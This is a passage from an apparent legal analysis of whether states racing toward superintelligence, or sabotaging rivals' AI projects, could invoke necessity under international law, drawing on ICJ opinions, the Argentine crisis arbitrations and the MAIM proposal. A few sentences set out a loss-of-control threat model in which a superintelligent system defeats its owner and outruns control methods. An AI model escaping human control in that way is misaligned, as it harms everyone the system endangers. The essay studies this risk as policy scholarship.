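A racing state might challenge the condition itself. Sloane finds little support for weighing interests in the cases that the ILC cites, and reports another scholar's view that the reference to the international community was new law when the ILC wrote it. The older doctrine put survival first, so Sloane's history helps a racing state here, although it did not help on the "only way" condition.

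The argument still faces serious obstacles. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) said in 1997 that the ban on seriously impairing the other state's essential interests is part of customary international law. The older doctrine also dates from a period when states could lawfully go to war. The racing state's rivals could invoke it too. Sloane does not want to revive the older doctrine. He argues for appraising the competing interests more openly, and would put human dignity and welfare above the state's right to exist.

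### Peremptory norms and the use of force

Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, with no weighing of interests. The ILC lists the peremptory norms that states have clearly accepted: the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right of self-determination.

Training an AI model breaches none of these norms, but using a decisive lead might. A government that used superintelligence to invade another country, or to rule its people permanently, would commit aggression or violate their right of self-determination. It could not plead necessity, even if it sincerely believed the world would be safer. A state that defends racing as a way to gain power over others is therefore relying on an advantage that it could not lawfully use in these ways.

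Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can excuse smaller uses of force. Aggression is the gravest unlawful use of force, and a raid to free hostages or burn one ship may not amount to it. If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, Article 26 does not stop a state from pleading necessity for the smaller act. Ago took this possibility seriously in 1980. In 1999 Belgium argued before the ICJ that necessity could justify NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which it said was meant to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe in Kosovo. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on the argument.

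The main obstacle to this view is the United Nations Charter, which forbids force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) identifies two lawful uses of force under the Charter, namely self-defence if an armed attack occurs and military action by the Security Council. If a state that failed to prove self-defence could then plead necessity on the same facts, it would get what Sloane calls "two bites at the apple", and the limits on self-defence would have little effect.

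According to the ILC, Article 25 does not cover conduct that the primary rules already regulate. The rules on force already set out when danger justifies force, so a state must find its justification there. The ILC applied this reasoning to humanitarian intervention, leaving its legality to the Charter and other rules on force. This seems the better view. Under it, a government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centres would have to argue self-defence.

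### A state whose survival is at stake

The 1996 opinion also contains the best authority for a state racing to develop AI. The General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, the court found that using them would generally break the laws of war. But it could not decide whether this would also be true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake.

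The seven judges who voted against this paragraph did not all object for the same reason. Three of them had also voted against the finding that international law contains no general ban on nuclear weapons, so they presumably thought the paragraph conceded too much to the nuclear powers.

Sloane lists the passage among the occasions on which states or courts have considered necessity as a defence. A lawyer for a state racing to develop AI could argue from this that if the court would not rule out a nuclear attack by a state whose survival was at stake, it could hardly condemn that state for skipping a safety test.

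However, the passage is about self-defence. The International Court of Justice referred to every state's "fundamental right" to survival, "and thus its right to resort to self-defence" under Article 51 of the Charter. Article 51 applies if an armed attack occurs. The response must be necessary and proportionate to that attack, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately. The judges held unanimously that a nuclear attack that fails to meet these requirements is unlawful. They were unsure which weapons a state may use when it already has the right to fight, but a rival's training run does not give a state that right.

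The court said it lacked the facts and the law to decide whether using nuclear weapons is lawful when a state's survival is at stake. One reason was that none of the governments defending limited use had explained exactly when it would be justified.

A racing state could still find some support in the opinion. The court gave great weight to a state's right to survival, and it declined to say that the danger to the rest of humanity always prevails over that right, even for weapons that it thought could "destroy all civilization". If Article 25 does involve weighing, this suggests that the interests of a state facing imminent destruction might sometimes prevail.

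Other passages would help the state's opponents. The right to survival belongs to "every State", which includes the rival and all the countries that are not racing. The International Court of Justice also told governments considering a nuclear response to bear in mind the "profound risks" of nuclear weapons, after several states had warned that a nuclear exchange would probably escalate. A state building superintelligence would similarly have to take into account the risk of losing control of it.

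All the judges agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. That duty rests largely on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and AI has no equivalent treaty. Even so, the duty undercuts any reading of the opinion as encouragement to race.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

A court weighing the interests in an AI race would need an account of how racing affects other states. Katzke and Futerman provide one, although they wrote it to persuade the racers.

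They grant the racers' premises about a decisive lead and survival, and assume that states are rational and well informed. On those assumptions, they find three dangers.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence can disable a country's nuclear forces, that country has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think the country might use a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even small nuclear weapons, and hope the war stays limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

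A state could race without this risk if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have no reason to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because rivals who cannot erase the lead by stealing the technology have more reason to attack.

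A state that avoids war may still lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the racers' assumptions are correct. A system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power can also defeat its owner. The very fast progress that a decisive lead requires would also leave little time to replace methods of control that stop working.

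Even a system that stays under control threatens the state that built it. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. An American project could end liberal democracy in the United States even if its purpose was to save liberal democracy from China.

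Katzke and Futerman call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, because both states would rather hold back, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. They illustrate it with invented payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 each | State 0, rival 2 |
| State races | State 2, rival 0 | 1 each |

The state does better by racing if its rival races (1 against 0), but much better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 against 2). In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

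These numbers also determine how much the state must trust its rival. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspections need not be perfect. They expect that satellites, whistleblowers and outside auditors could detect a project that needs enormous data centres.

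One reply a racing state could make is that winning alone is worth more than assumed. If it is worth 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, and if it is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough. A government that suspects its rival of wanting to dominate others, not just survive, will put the rival's payoff in that range. But a racing state that claimed to value its own victory so highly would have trouble convincing a judge that it only wanted to be safe.

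Inspections may also prove harder than the paper suggests. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that states could hide a project more easily if they learned to spread training across many small sites or to train with much less computing power. And a racer can doubt that rivals would attack a nuclear power, since a limited war might escalate. These objections are fair, and the paper does not prove that racing is always irrational, but it does show that a race endangers other people even on the racers' own assumptions, which is what matters under Article 25.

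### Whether the right winner would protect everyone

Advocates of racing would say that they have taken other countries into account. In their view, somebody will build superintelligence, and everyone is safer if a democracy does it first.

Katzke and Futerman offer an example that a state racing to build superintelligence could use. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure that it can control it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it would regard as a catastrophe whatever the outcome. Racing then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and holding back a 20% risk, so a government concerned only with its own survival would race.

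The calculation is different for Brazil and India. If the United States holds back, there is an 80% chance that nobody builds superintelligence. If it races, there is a 10% chance that the system escapes human control and a 90% chance that the United States can impose its will on these countries. Whether they would prefer that it hold back depends on how bad they would consider US domination.

If *d* is the harm of American domination, on a scale where 1 is a catastrophe, the expected harm to other countries is 0.1 + 0.9*d* from racing and 0.2 from holding back. Racing is better for them only if *d* is below about 0.11, meaning that they consider American domination less than about a ninth as bad as a catastrophe. Some close allies might, but most governments value their independence far more than that, and China would put *d* close to 1.

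The case for racing is stronger if the rival is likely to go ahead anyway. If there is a 90% chance that China builds superintelligence, racing is better for other countries unless they consider American domination almost nine-tenths as bad as catastrophe. So the claim that the right winner would protect everyone depends heavily on the claim that somebody is bound to win. The example also leaves out the risk of war, and including it would make racing look worse.

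The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his view that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to run "the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". They do not rely on it, because they expect states to act in their own interests. Article 25 is closer to Compton's perspective, since under it the interests of the international community count even when the acting state would prefer to ignore them.

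A racing state would object that a court should weigh only the breach, not the whole race. Article 25 does concern what the particular act would impair, and a late notification or a shortened safety test may seem to do little harm. But to prove that the breach was necessary, the state must argue that the breach could decide who gets superintelligence, so it can hardly claim that the same breach made no serious difference to anyone else.

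The state could come closer to meeting the condition by reducing the threat to other countries. It might admit foreign inspectors, share control of the system with other governments or bind itself by treaty not to use the system against them. If most of the countries at risk then supported the project, which they could not do if it were a secret national programme, a judge would find it much harder to say that it sacrificed their interests.

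Some breaches would satisfy the condition without any of this. Suppose a government seizes foreign-owned chips, in violation of a treaty that protects foreign investors, and uses them to test its hospitals and power grid against an expected AI attack. It pays the owners and returns the chips afterwards. The owners lose some time and may lose some profit, but the seizure does not take away any state's independence. Vattel allowed something similar, since he thought a nation in need could take foreigners' ships and wagons if it paid for their use.

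## Argentina's financial crisis and states that cause their own emergency

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency. Hungary's plea over the Danube dam would have failed on this ground too, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) dealt with the point in a single paragraph. Arbitrators considered the rule at much greater length after Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, and they disagreed about how to apply it. The rule is a serious obstacle for a state racing to develop AI, because the danger it would cite comes from a race it is taking part in.

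### The collapse of the peso

From 1991 Argentina kept one peso equal to one US dollar. By 2001 the economy was in recession, and people were changing their pesos into dollars and sending the money abroad. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, raised its support to $21.6 billion that September, but money continued to leave the country. On 1 December the government limited bank withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots left 28 people dead, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December. At the worst point almost half the population lived in poverty, and about a quarter could not afford enough food.

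In January 2002 the government ended the peg with an Emergency Law that it had drafted in six days. The law hurt American companies that had invested in Argentina's gas industry on the promise of tariffs calculated in dollars and adjusted for American inflation. The government converted the tariffs into pesos at the old rate and froze them. By the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.36 pesos, so a charge that had been worth a dollar was worth about 30 cents.

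The companies brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Tribunals at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, heard the claims. According to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), CMS, a shareholder in a gas pipeline company, filed its claim in July 2001 because Argentina had stopped the inflation adjustments before the collapse.

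Argentina pleaded necessity under customary international law and also relied on Article XI of the treaty, which allows measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for the protection of a state's essential security interests. Article XI does not exclude states that contributed to their own emergency, so Argentina's role in causing the crisis would matter less if the tribunals treated the article as a separate defence.

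### How five tribunals judged the same crisis

| Case | Did Argentina contribute? | Did it have other means? | Result | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Yes, substantially | Yes | Necessity rejected | Reasoning criticised, but the ruling stood |
| LG&E (2006) | Not proved | No | Necessity accepted for almost 17 months | No ruling |
| Enron (2007) | Yes, substantially | Yes | Necessity rejected | Ruling on necessity annulled in 2010 |
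| Sempra (2007) | Yes, substantially | Yes | Necessity rejected | Whole award annulled in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Its policies were reasonable | None that would have spared investors | Article XI accepted for most measures | Award upheld in 2011 |

The CMS tribunal found that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes. It traced the domestic causes to government policies of the 1990s and an earlier crisis in the 1980s, and held that they had contributed substantially. Economists had suggested other ways to respond, such as adopting the dollar outright or subsidising the people and industries worst affected. The tribunal declined to say which policy would have been best, because it only needed to establish that Argentina had a choice.

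The Enron tribunal reasoned in much the same way. Since the causes were partly domestic, it concluded that Argentina had "to an extent" made a substantial contribution to the crisis. The problem had built up over a decade under several governments, but the state had to answer for all of them. In considering whether Argentina had other means of responding, the tribunal relied on an economist, Sebastián Edwards, who thought that Argentina could have devalued the peso without converting dollar contracts. The Sempra tribunal's reasoning was almost identical.

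The tribunal in LG&E, another gas case, accepted Argentina's plea, although two of its three arbitrators also sat on tribunals that rejected it, one in CMS and the other in Enron. It relied mainly on Article XI but held that Article 25 supported the same conclusion. It found that LG&E had not proved that Argentina contributed to the crisis, and that the government had tried to make the crisis less severe. The tribunal thought a broad recovery package was the only possible response, even if the government could have designed it differently. It excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and left LG&E to bear its losses for that period.

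*International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises* argues that the LG&E tribunal misplaced the burden of proof. Manton agrees, because a state that pleads necessity has to prove that it meets the conditions. Manton also thinks the tribunal applied the "only way" condition far too leniently, because its reasoning would excuse almost any comprehensive plan, including one that did little good or went much further than needed.

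Continental Casualty, an American insurer, brought a claim over losses on its Argentine subsidiary's bank deposits and government debt. The tribunal decided most of the case under Article XI. IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* highlights that the tribunal did not interpret "necessary" in that article by the standard in customary international law.

In its award, the tribunal examined in detail what Argentina could have done earlier. Continental argued that stricter budgets would have saved the peg, but the tribunal answered that Argentina had made serious efforts with the IMF's support. In May 2001 the IMF's head had praised the government for responding "promptly and effectively", though a later IMF evaluation criticised its weak implementation of the programme. Leaving the peg earlier would have forced similar losses on people who held Argentine debt, so Continental could not complain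 that Argentina had not done so.

The tribunal refused to excuse one measure, Argentina's December 2004 offer to replace unpaid treasury bills with new securities worth about 30 cents on the dollar if holders gave up their other rights. Argentina's finances were returning to normal by then, so neither Article XI nor customary necessity covered the offer. Continental received $2.8 million for the offer and lost all its other claims, according to Investment Treaty News.

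### What the annulment committees decided

ICSID has no appeal court, and a mistake of law is not enough to annul an award. A party can ask a committee of three for annulment only on narrow grounds, such as a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers or a failure to give reasons.

In 2007 the committee in CMS criticised the tribunal for treating Article XI and Article 25 as the same test. When Article XI applies, as with the trade security exception, there is no breach to excuse. But the committee thought it had no power to correct the error, so Argentina still owed CMS $133.2 million. Three years later the committee in Sempra held that, through the same confusion, the tribunal had failed to apply Article XI, and it annulled the entire $128 million award, according to *Major New Development in Argentine Crisis Case at ICSID* (Peterson, 2010).

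The committee in Enron, a month after Sempra, examined the meaning of Article 25 most closely. It accepted that the tribunal could prefer one economist to another. But Edwards had given an opinion about economic policy, and an economist may call a policy misguided without implying that the state has lost its defence. The committee found that the tribunal had drawn a legal conclusion from his opinion without first deciding what "the only way" and "contributed" mean in law.

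The committee listed questions that the tribunal had skipped. One was whether a lawful measure still counts as another way to safeguard the state's interest if it is likely to be less effective than the unlawful one. Suppose the unlawful measure is 90% likely to be 90% effective, and the lawful one is 50% likely to be 60% effective. On average, the first gives 81% protection and the second 30%. Manton answers that courts cannot work with such figures and should ask only whether the lawful measure would have been good enough to safeguard the interest.

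Manton thinks a tribunal may use hindsight when it judges what alternatives a state had, because an innocent state should not bear the consequences of another's mistake. But the International Law Commission (ILC) judges the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time. If both are right, a state that broke its obligations out of reasonable fear of a rival's AI could still lose its plea if a cheap defence, unknown at the time, turned out to have existed.

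### Why the tribunals measured contribution differently

Article 25(2)(b) bars the plea if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". Read literally, this would exclude almost any state in an emergency, so the ILC's commentary requires a contribution that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". But a state's contribution can be substantial without being the only cause. In the Suez cases, which concerned water companies in Argentina, the tribunal stressed that the word is "contribute", not "cause" or "create".

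Neither text explains how to tell a substantial contribution from an incidental one. The Suez tribunal listed high public spending, poor tax collection and slow reactions to early signs of trouble as domestic causes of the crisis. It added that if foreign causes alone had produced the crisis, other countries should have suffered as badly. Manton replies that Argentina never claimed to have played no part, so this comparison did not show how large its part was.

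The tribunals also disagreed about when to blame a state for its own crisis. The Continental tribunal considered whether Argentina had acted reasonably. In Impregilo, another water case, a majority held that "well-intended but ill-conceived policies" are enough to blame a state, because otherwise a court would have to find that one government after another had bad motives. Brigitte Stern, who dissented on this point in Impregilo and in a similar case, wanted strong evidence before blaming a state for an economic crisis. She asked whether the United States should be held responsible for the worldwide sub-prime crisis because its regulator had not watched the banks closely enough.

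Manton would apply the bar only to a state that deliberately caused its own emergency, either intending it or knowing it was virtually certain to follow. His example is Zimbabwe, which supported farm invaders to win their votes and later pleaded necessity over the disorder. A tribunal rejected the plea.

History partly supports Manton, because tribunals hardly mentioned the condition before the Argentine cases. In 1905 a tribunal excused Venezuela for its treatment of a French company even though Venezuela had caused the problem by granting the company rights over disputed land. When governments discussed the ILC's draft in 1980, several had doubts about the condition. West Germany thought, for example, that a state that had failed to mark a reef should still be allowed to bomb a tanker that ran aground on it, to save its coast.

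This reading, however, is hard to reconcile with current law. The ICJ counted Hungary's conduct against it without finding that Hungary had wanted an emergency, and the ILC's word "substantial" refers to the size of a state's contribution, not its motive. A state racing to develop AI could cite Manton for a narrower rule but would be unwise to count on a court adopting it.

### One formula for very different emergencies

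Sloane thinks Article 25 has a more basic problem than any one of its conditions. States and courts have considered necessity in disputes over refugees, seized ships, trade, debt and humanitarian intervention, and Article 25 applies the same formula to all of them. Sloane thinks necessity works better as a rule within a particular field, such as trade law, where it has a clear purpose and effective institutions control its use. Because the ILC's articles are laid out like a treaty, tribunals are also tempted to apply the wording mechanically.

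Sloane also doubts that international law can rank competing interests as national law does. Manton replies that lawyers already make such comparisons when they judge whether self-defence or a countermeasure is proportionate. He argues that the answer is clear in most cases; Argentina's hardship, for example, plainly outweighed the investors' losses. For close cases, he would require the interest the state protects to clearly outweigh the one it sacrifices.

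Better drafting could settle several of these disputes. Roberto Ago's original version of the article barred the plea if the breach sacrificed an interest "comparable or superior" to the one it protected. The drafting committee replaced this with the current wording on serious impairment but insisted that the meaning was the same. Restoring Ago's wording would make clear that a court must compare the interests. A new text could also specify whether carelessness counts as contribution, who has to prove contribution, and whether tribunals may use hindsight. Such rules would have given the Enron tribunal legal questions to put to its economists.

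However the rule is worded, a court would still have to determine what caused a financial crash or an AI race, and the two rivals would still need a judge they both accept. Sloane is right that these difficulties vary from one dispute to another. For example, Manton's reasons for a narrow contribution rule fit Argentina far better than they fit an AI race.

One of his reasons is that a state usually suffers most from its own emergency, so it gains little from its earlier mistakes. Argentina did not profit from its collapse, but a state racing to develop AI hopes to profit enormously, because the programme that creates the danger may also win it a decisive lead. He also argues that the state may still have to compensate those it harms, which discourages abuse. Argentina could repay a gas company, but no state could compensate the world for losing control of superintelligence. These differences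 make the case for a strict rule stronger for AI development than it was for Argentina.

### What governments have said about the race

A government's own statements can be damaging evidence that it contributed to its emergency. According to Manton, the tribunal in EDF, one of the later Argentine cases, relied on little more than a former president's admission in a newspaper column. Lawyers opposing a state racing to develop AI would have much more evidence.

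*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposes removing regulations that slow AI companies down and speeding up permits for data centres. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That November, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Trump likewise said at the September 2026 summit that he would leave AI regulation unchanged.

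American lawyers could answer that the record is more mixed. The Action Plan also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks. Politicians often describe competition as a race, and doing so does not by itself speed up a rival's research. A court would care more about what the government spent, which rules it removed and which offers it refused.

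China's documents are less openly competitive. In 2017 its government described AI as a new focus of international competition and adopted a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, China published a plan for global cooperation on governing AI, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for this purpose. The next month, the government set targets for spreading AI through most of the Chinese economy by 2030.

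China could therefore say that it never refused to cooperate. But it has spent heavily to become a leader in AI, and Xi called for human control without offering any limits. There is stronger evidence that the United States declared a race and resisted limits. A court would find plenty of evidence against both countries on funding and ambition.

### Whether the state's race made the danger worse

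A state's conduct counts as contribution only if it helped cause the danger the state pleads. If the United States pleaded that China was about to gain a decisive lead, a court would have to consider whether American conduct had made that more likely. For example, American announcements and spending could persuade China to spend more, American discoveries could show Chinese researchers what works, and a refusal to negotiate would leave China's programme without limits.

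The United States could reasonably reply that its controls on chip exports have reduced the danger it cites. They were meant to slow China down, and China's shortage of advanced chips suggests that they have had some effect. China could make no similar claim, since it has no comparable control over American computing power. But the chip controls would not answer the charge that the United States had turned down a chance to limit both programmes.

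A court might measure a state's contribution to its own emergency by estimating how much its conduct raised the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead within three years. If the chance would have been 20% had the state sought limits instead of racing, its conduct accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points, or three-fifths of the danger. If the chance would have been 45% anyway, its conduct accounts for 5 points, or a tenth. Nobody could calculate these numbers precisely, but relevant evidence would include Chinese or American budgets that rose in direct response to the other side's announcements.

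Article 25 bars a state from invoking necessity if it contributed to the emergency, whether or not it was the first to do so. A racing state would probably reply that its rival started the race, but a state that enters second and doubles the pace has still contributed. If a state only defended itself, for example by securing its laboratories and protecting its power grid, a court could treat those measures as incidental because they do not push the rival to go faster.

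The state might also argue that the race would have happened anyway. The Continental tribunal gives this argument some support, because it considered whether other policies would have avoided the crisis. But if each rival could escape responsibility by showing that the other would have raced regardless, neither of two determined states would count as contributing to their race. It makes little sense to excuse two people who each light a fire big enough to burn down the same house. A court should therefore also consider how much each state actually added to the race. The argument would be more convincing if the state had offered to stop and its rival had continued.

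A government can more plausibly blame private companies if it largely stayed out of the race. Stern's objection about the sub-prime crisis applies here too, because a state does not control everything that happens in its markets. But the ICJ counted Hungary's omissions as well as its acts, so a government that saw the danger and declined to regulate could still have contributed to the emergency. A government that told companies to win, removed rules at their request and helped them to build data centres would find it very hard to argue that private companies alone were responsible for the race.

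Argentina could at least point out that the IMF had approved its policies. A state racing to build superintelligence could not make a similar argument, because no comparable international body has endorsed such a race.

### When two racing states blame each other

Suppose country A announces that it will dominate AI and subsidises its laboratories, and country B responds by doubling its own AI budget. A third country proposes a verified cap on the largest systems, but both refuse. Two years later, each believes the other is months from superintelligence, and each cites the other's programme to justify skipping a risk assessment that it owes its neighbours.

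Each country has to prove that the other's programme is a grave and imminent peril. The more dangerous A shows B's programme to be, the harder it is for B to deny that it contributed to the emergency by driving the race, and B's evidence has the same effect on A's plea. Both countries also refused the cap, which would have reduced the danger to each. Under the approach of the CMS and Suez tribunals, both pleas fail and both countries are responsible to the neighbours for the missing assessments.

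On Manton's approach, neither plea would fail on this ground, because both countries wanted to win and neither set out to put itself in danger. A court would then turn to the other conditions. The refusal of the cap would still count heavily, because either country would struggle to argue that it had no other way to protect itself. In an ordinary race, then, the strict and narrow rules lead to much the same result.

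Suppose A elects a new government in the third year, which cuts the programme, accepts the cap and invites inspectors, but B refuses and keeps going. By the time A breaks an obligation, it may have no other way to protect itself. Under the Enron tribunal's view that a state answers for all its governments, A's plea of necessity would still fail, because A's part in the earlier race helped to produce B's programme.

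Ago foresaw this kind of case when he asked the International Law Commission whether it was fair to deny any excuse to a state whose own lax financial policy had put it in extreme danger. Refusing state A's plea would punish its people for a policy they had voted to end, and it would give future governments less reason to leave a race. A fairer rule would let a state regain the plea of necessity once it had made a serious effort, at real sacrifice, to undo its contribution to the emergency. Toning down its speeches would not be enough, because governments could then keep racing quietly and still use the plea.

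The contribution rule does not prevent a country that never joined the AI race from pleading necessity. If Kenya or Norway had built no frontier systems, supported limits on AI, and then broke a trade obligation to protect its hospitals from an AI attack, it would still have to meet the other conditions, but nobody could say it had helped cause the emergency.

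## Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to disable it instead of racing against it. The state might seriously plead necessity for the sabotage, because the rival may have done nothing that would support any other legal excuse. The strength of the plea would depend on whether the state fears that the rival will use superintelligence to dominate others, or that the rival will lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own people.

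### The proposal to deter a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that powerful states will try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because it would endanger them whether or not the rival kept control of it. They expect these states to threaten sabotage and, if threats fail, to carry it out before the rival can finish. If every government understands this, they think, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

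Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. The threats range from covert interference to missile strikes on data centres, though they think strikes are probably unnecessary. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and admit inspectors, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They also hope the fear of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

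Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states could not tell when a rival had crossed the line and that sabotage would probably only delay the rival. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that the threat is "unilateral and coercive".

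In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the coercive act is the bid for dominance, which "can be considered an act of war". They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation".

Germany defended its invasion of Belgium with a doctrine of self-preservation, which Article 25 replaced with a test that also protects the target state. Supporters of deterrence are predicting what governments will come to tolerate, but under current law, a state that sabotaged a rival's project would first have to establish which rules it had broken and then find an excuse for breaking them.

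### Force and intervention

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. A missile strike on a data centre would plainly be force, but cyber operations are harder to classify. According to International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), several states, including Australia, Estonia, France and the United States, classify them mainly by their consequences. An operation that set a data centre on fire would probably count as force, while one that wasted a month of computing time probably would not. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, was a use of force, but no state has said so.

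The Charter also forbids threats of force, so the deterrence proposal may breach it even if no attack takes place. For example, a government might breach the Charter just by announcing that it would bomb any laboratory close to superintelligence.

Sabotage that falls short of force may still violate the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is free to decide. States are free to decide whether to build AI models, since no treaty in force limits their training. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by interfering with the data it relies on. In their summary of the chapter for the Lieber Institute, *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they write that coercion depends on the intended outcome, so the operation might be unlawful intervention if the United States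 meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative.

A secret operation that only slows a project might not coerce the other government, because that government does not know it has a choice to make. Deterrence, however, works only if the rival knows about the threat and changes its plans. The more closely a government follows the advice to make its threats clear, the easier it becomes to prove coercion.

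### Whether unauthorised access violates sovereignty

A state may not normally exercise its power on another's territory without permission. States disagree about how this rule applies to breaking into a computer from abroad. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) applies their positions to the infrastructure used to train AI.

France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state violates sovereignty, even if it does no damage. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) presents the African Union's position as a rejection of the approach in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, written by an international group of experts. Under the manual's approach, which most Western states share, an operation violates sovereignty only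 if it causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The United States has avoided taking a position.

If Chinese agents covertly spoiled an American company's training run but left every machine intact, France would consider the break-in itself a violation of sovereignty. Most Western states would require the Americans to show a loss of functionality, which could be difficult if the fault stayed hidden for months. Britain would ask only whether China had intervened unlawfully. Because the United States has left itself free to break into other states' networks, it could struggle to name the rule that China had broken. China would find it easier to complain about an American operation, because it has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015.

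Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward the French view, partly because states that regard AI models as national assets now need the protection it offers. That seems plausible but incomplete, because the two leading AI powers are also skilled at breaking into other states' computer systems, and one of them has not accepted the rule.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) suggests that such designations could affect how the rules on sovereignty apply. Sabotaging a data centre that trains models is much more likely to interfere with a governmental function if the centre also runs hospital systems.

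### Why necessity becomes the main plea

A government accused of sabotage would probably deny having broken any rule. Corn and Jensen lend this some support. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and conclude that carefully designed operations could impede China's AI work without crossing any legal threshold, though they do not recommend such operations. Their chapter also reviews countermeasures and necessity, but if its main conclusion is right, the United States might not need either as an excuse.

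A state's denial that its sabotage broke international law becomes less convincing as the operation becomes more ambitious. Stopping a major project for months would probably cause a loss of functionality, and doing it to force a change of policy would look like intervention. The state would then need one of the excuses in the Articles on State Responsibility.

Self-defence requires an armed attack, actual or imminent. In their summary, Corn and Jensen call China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to meet that threshold or to amount to a use of force against the United States. Calling a bid for dominance an act of war does not satisfy the Charter's requirement of an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may defend itself when its last chance to stop an attack is about to pass. But someone must still be preparing an attack, and a laboratory training a model may have no such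 plan.

A state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrong the target has already committed. Corn and Jensen conclude that AI research is usually not an unlawful intervention, so it rarely justifies countermeasures. But a government that lets its laboratories build a dangerous system without safeguards may already be breaching its duty of due diligence, and an endangered state could then use countermeasures to try to make it comply. Any sabotage would have to aim at securing better safeguards, not at destroying the project. A careful, well-controlled project that threatened other states only through its success would not breach this duty.

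The remaining defense is necessity, which *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) describes as an overlooked option for states facing hostile cyber operations. A state can invoke it even if the target has committed no wrong and launched no armed attack. The danger can come from a state, a criminal gang or an unknown source.

### Rule 26 and the positions of states

Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* allows a state to plead necessity when responding to acts that gravely and imminently endanger an essential interest, "whether cyber in nature or not", if it has no other means of protecting that interest. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that this reads as a permission, whereas Article 25 begins by forbidding the plea. Rule 26 also omits the conditions that the response must not seriously harm other states and that the acting state must not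 have contributed to the danger. The commentary includes both, so a government that quoted only the rule would be hiding the two hardest parts of the test.

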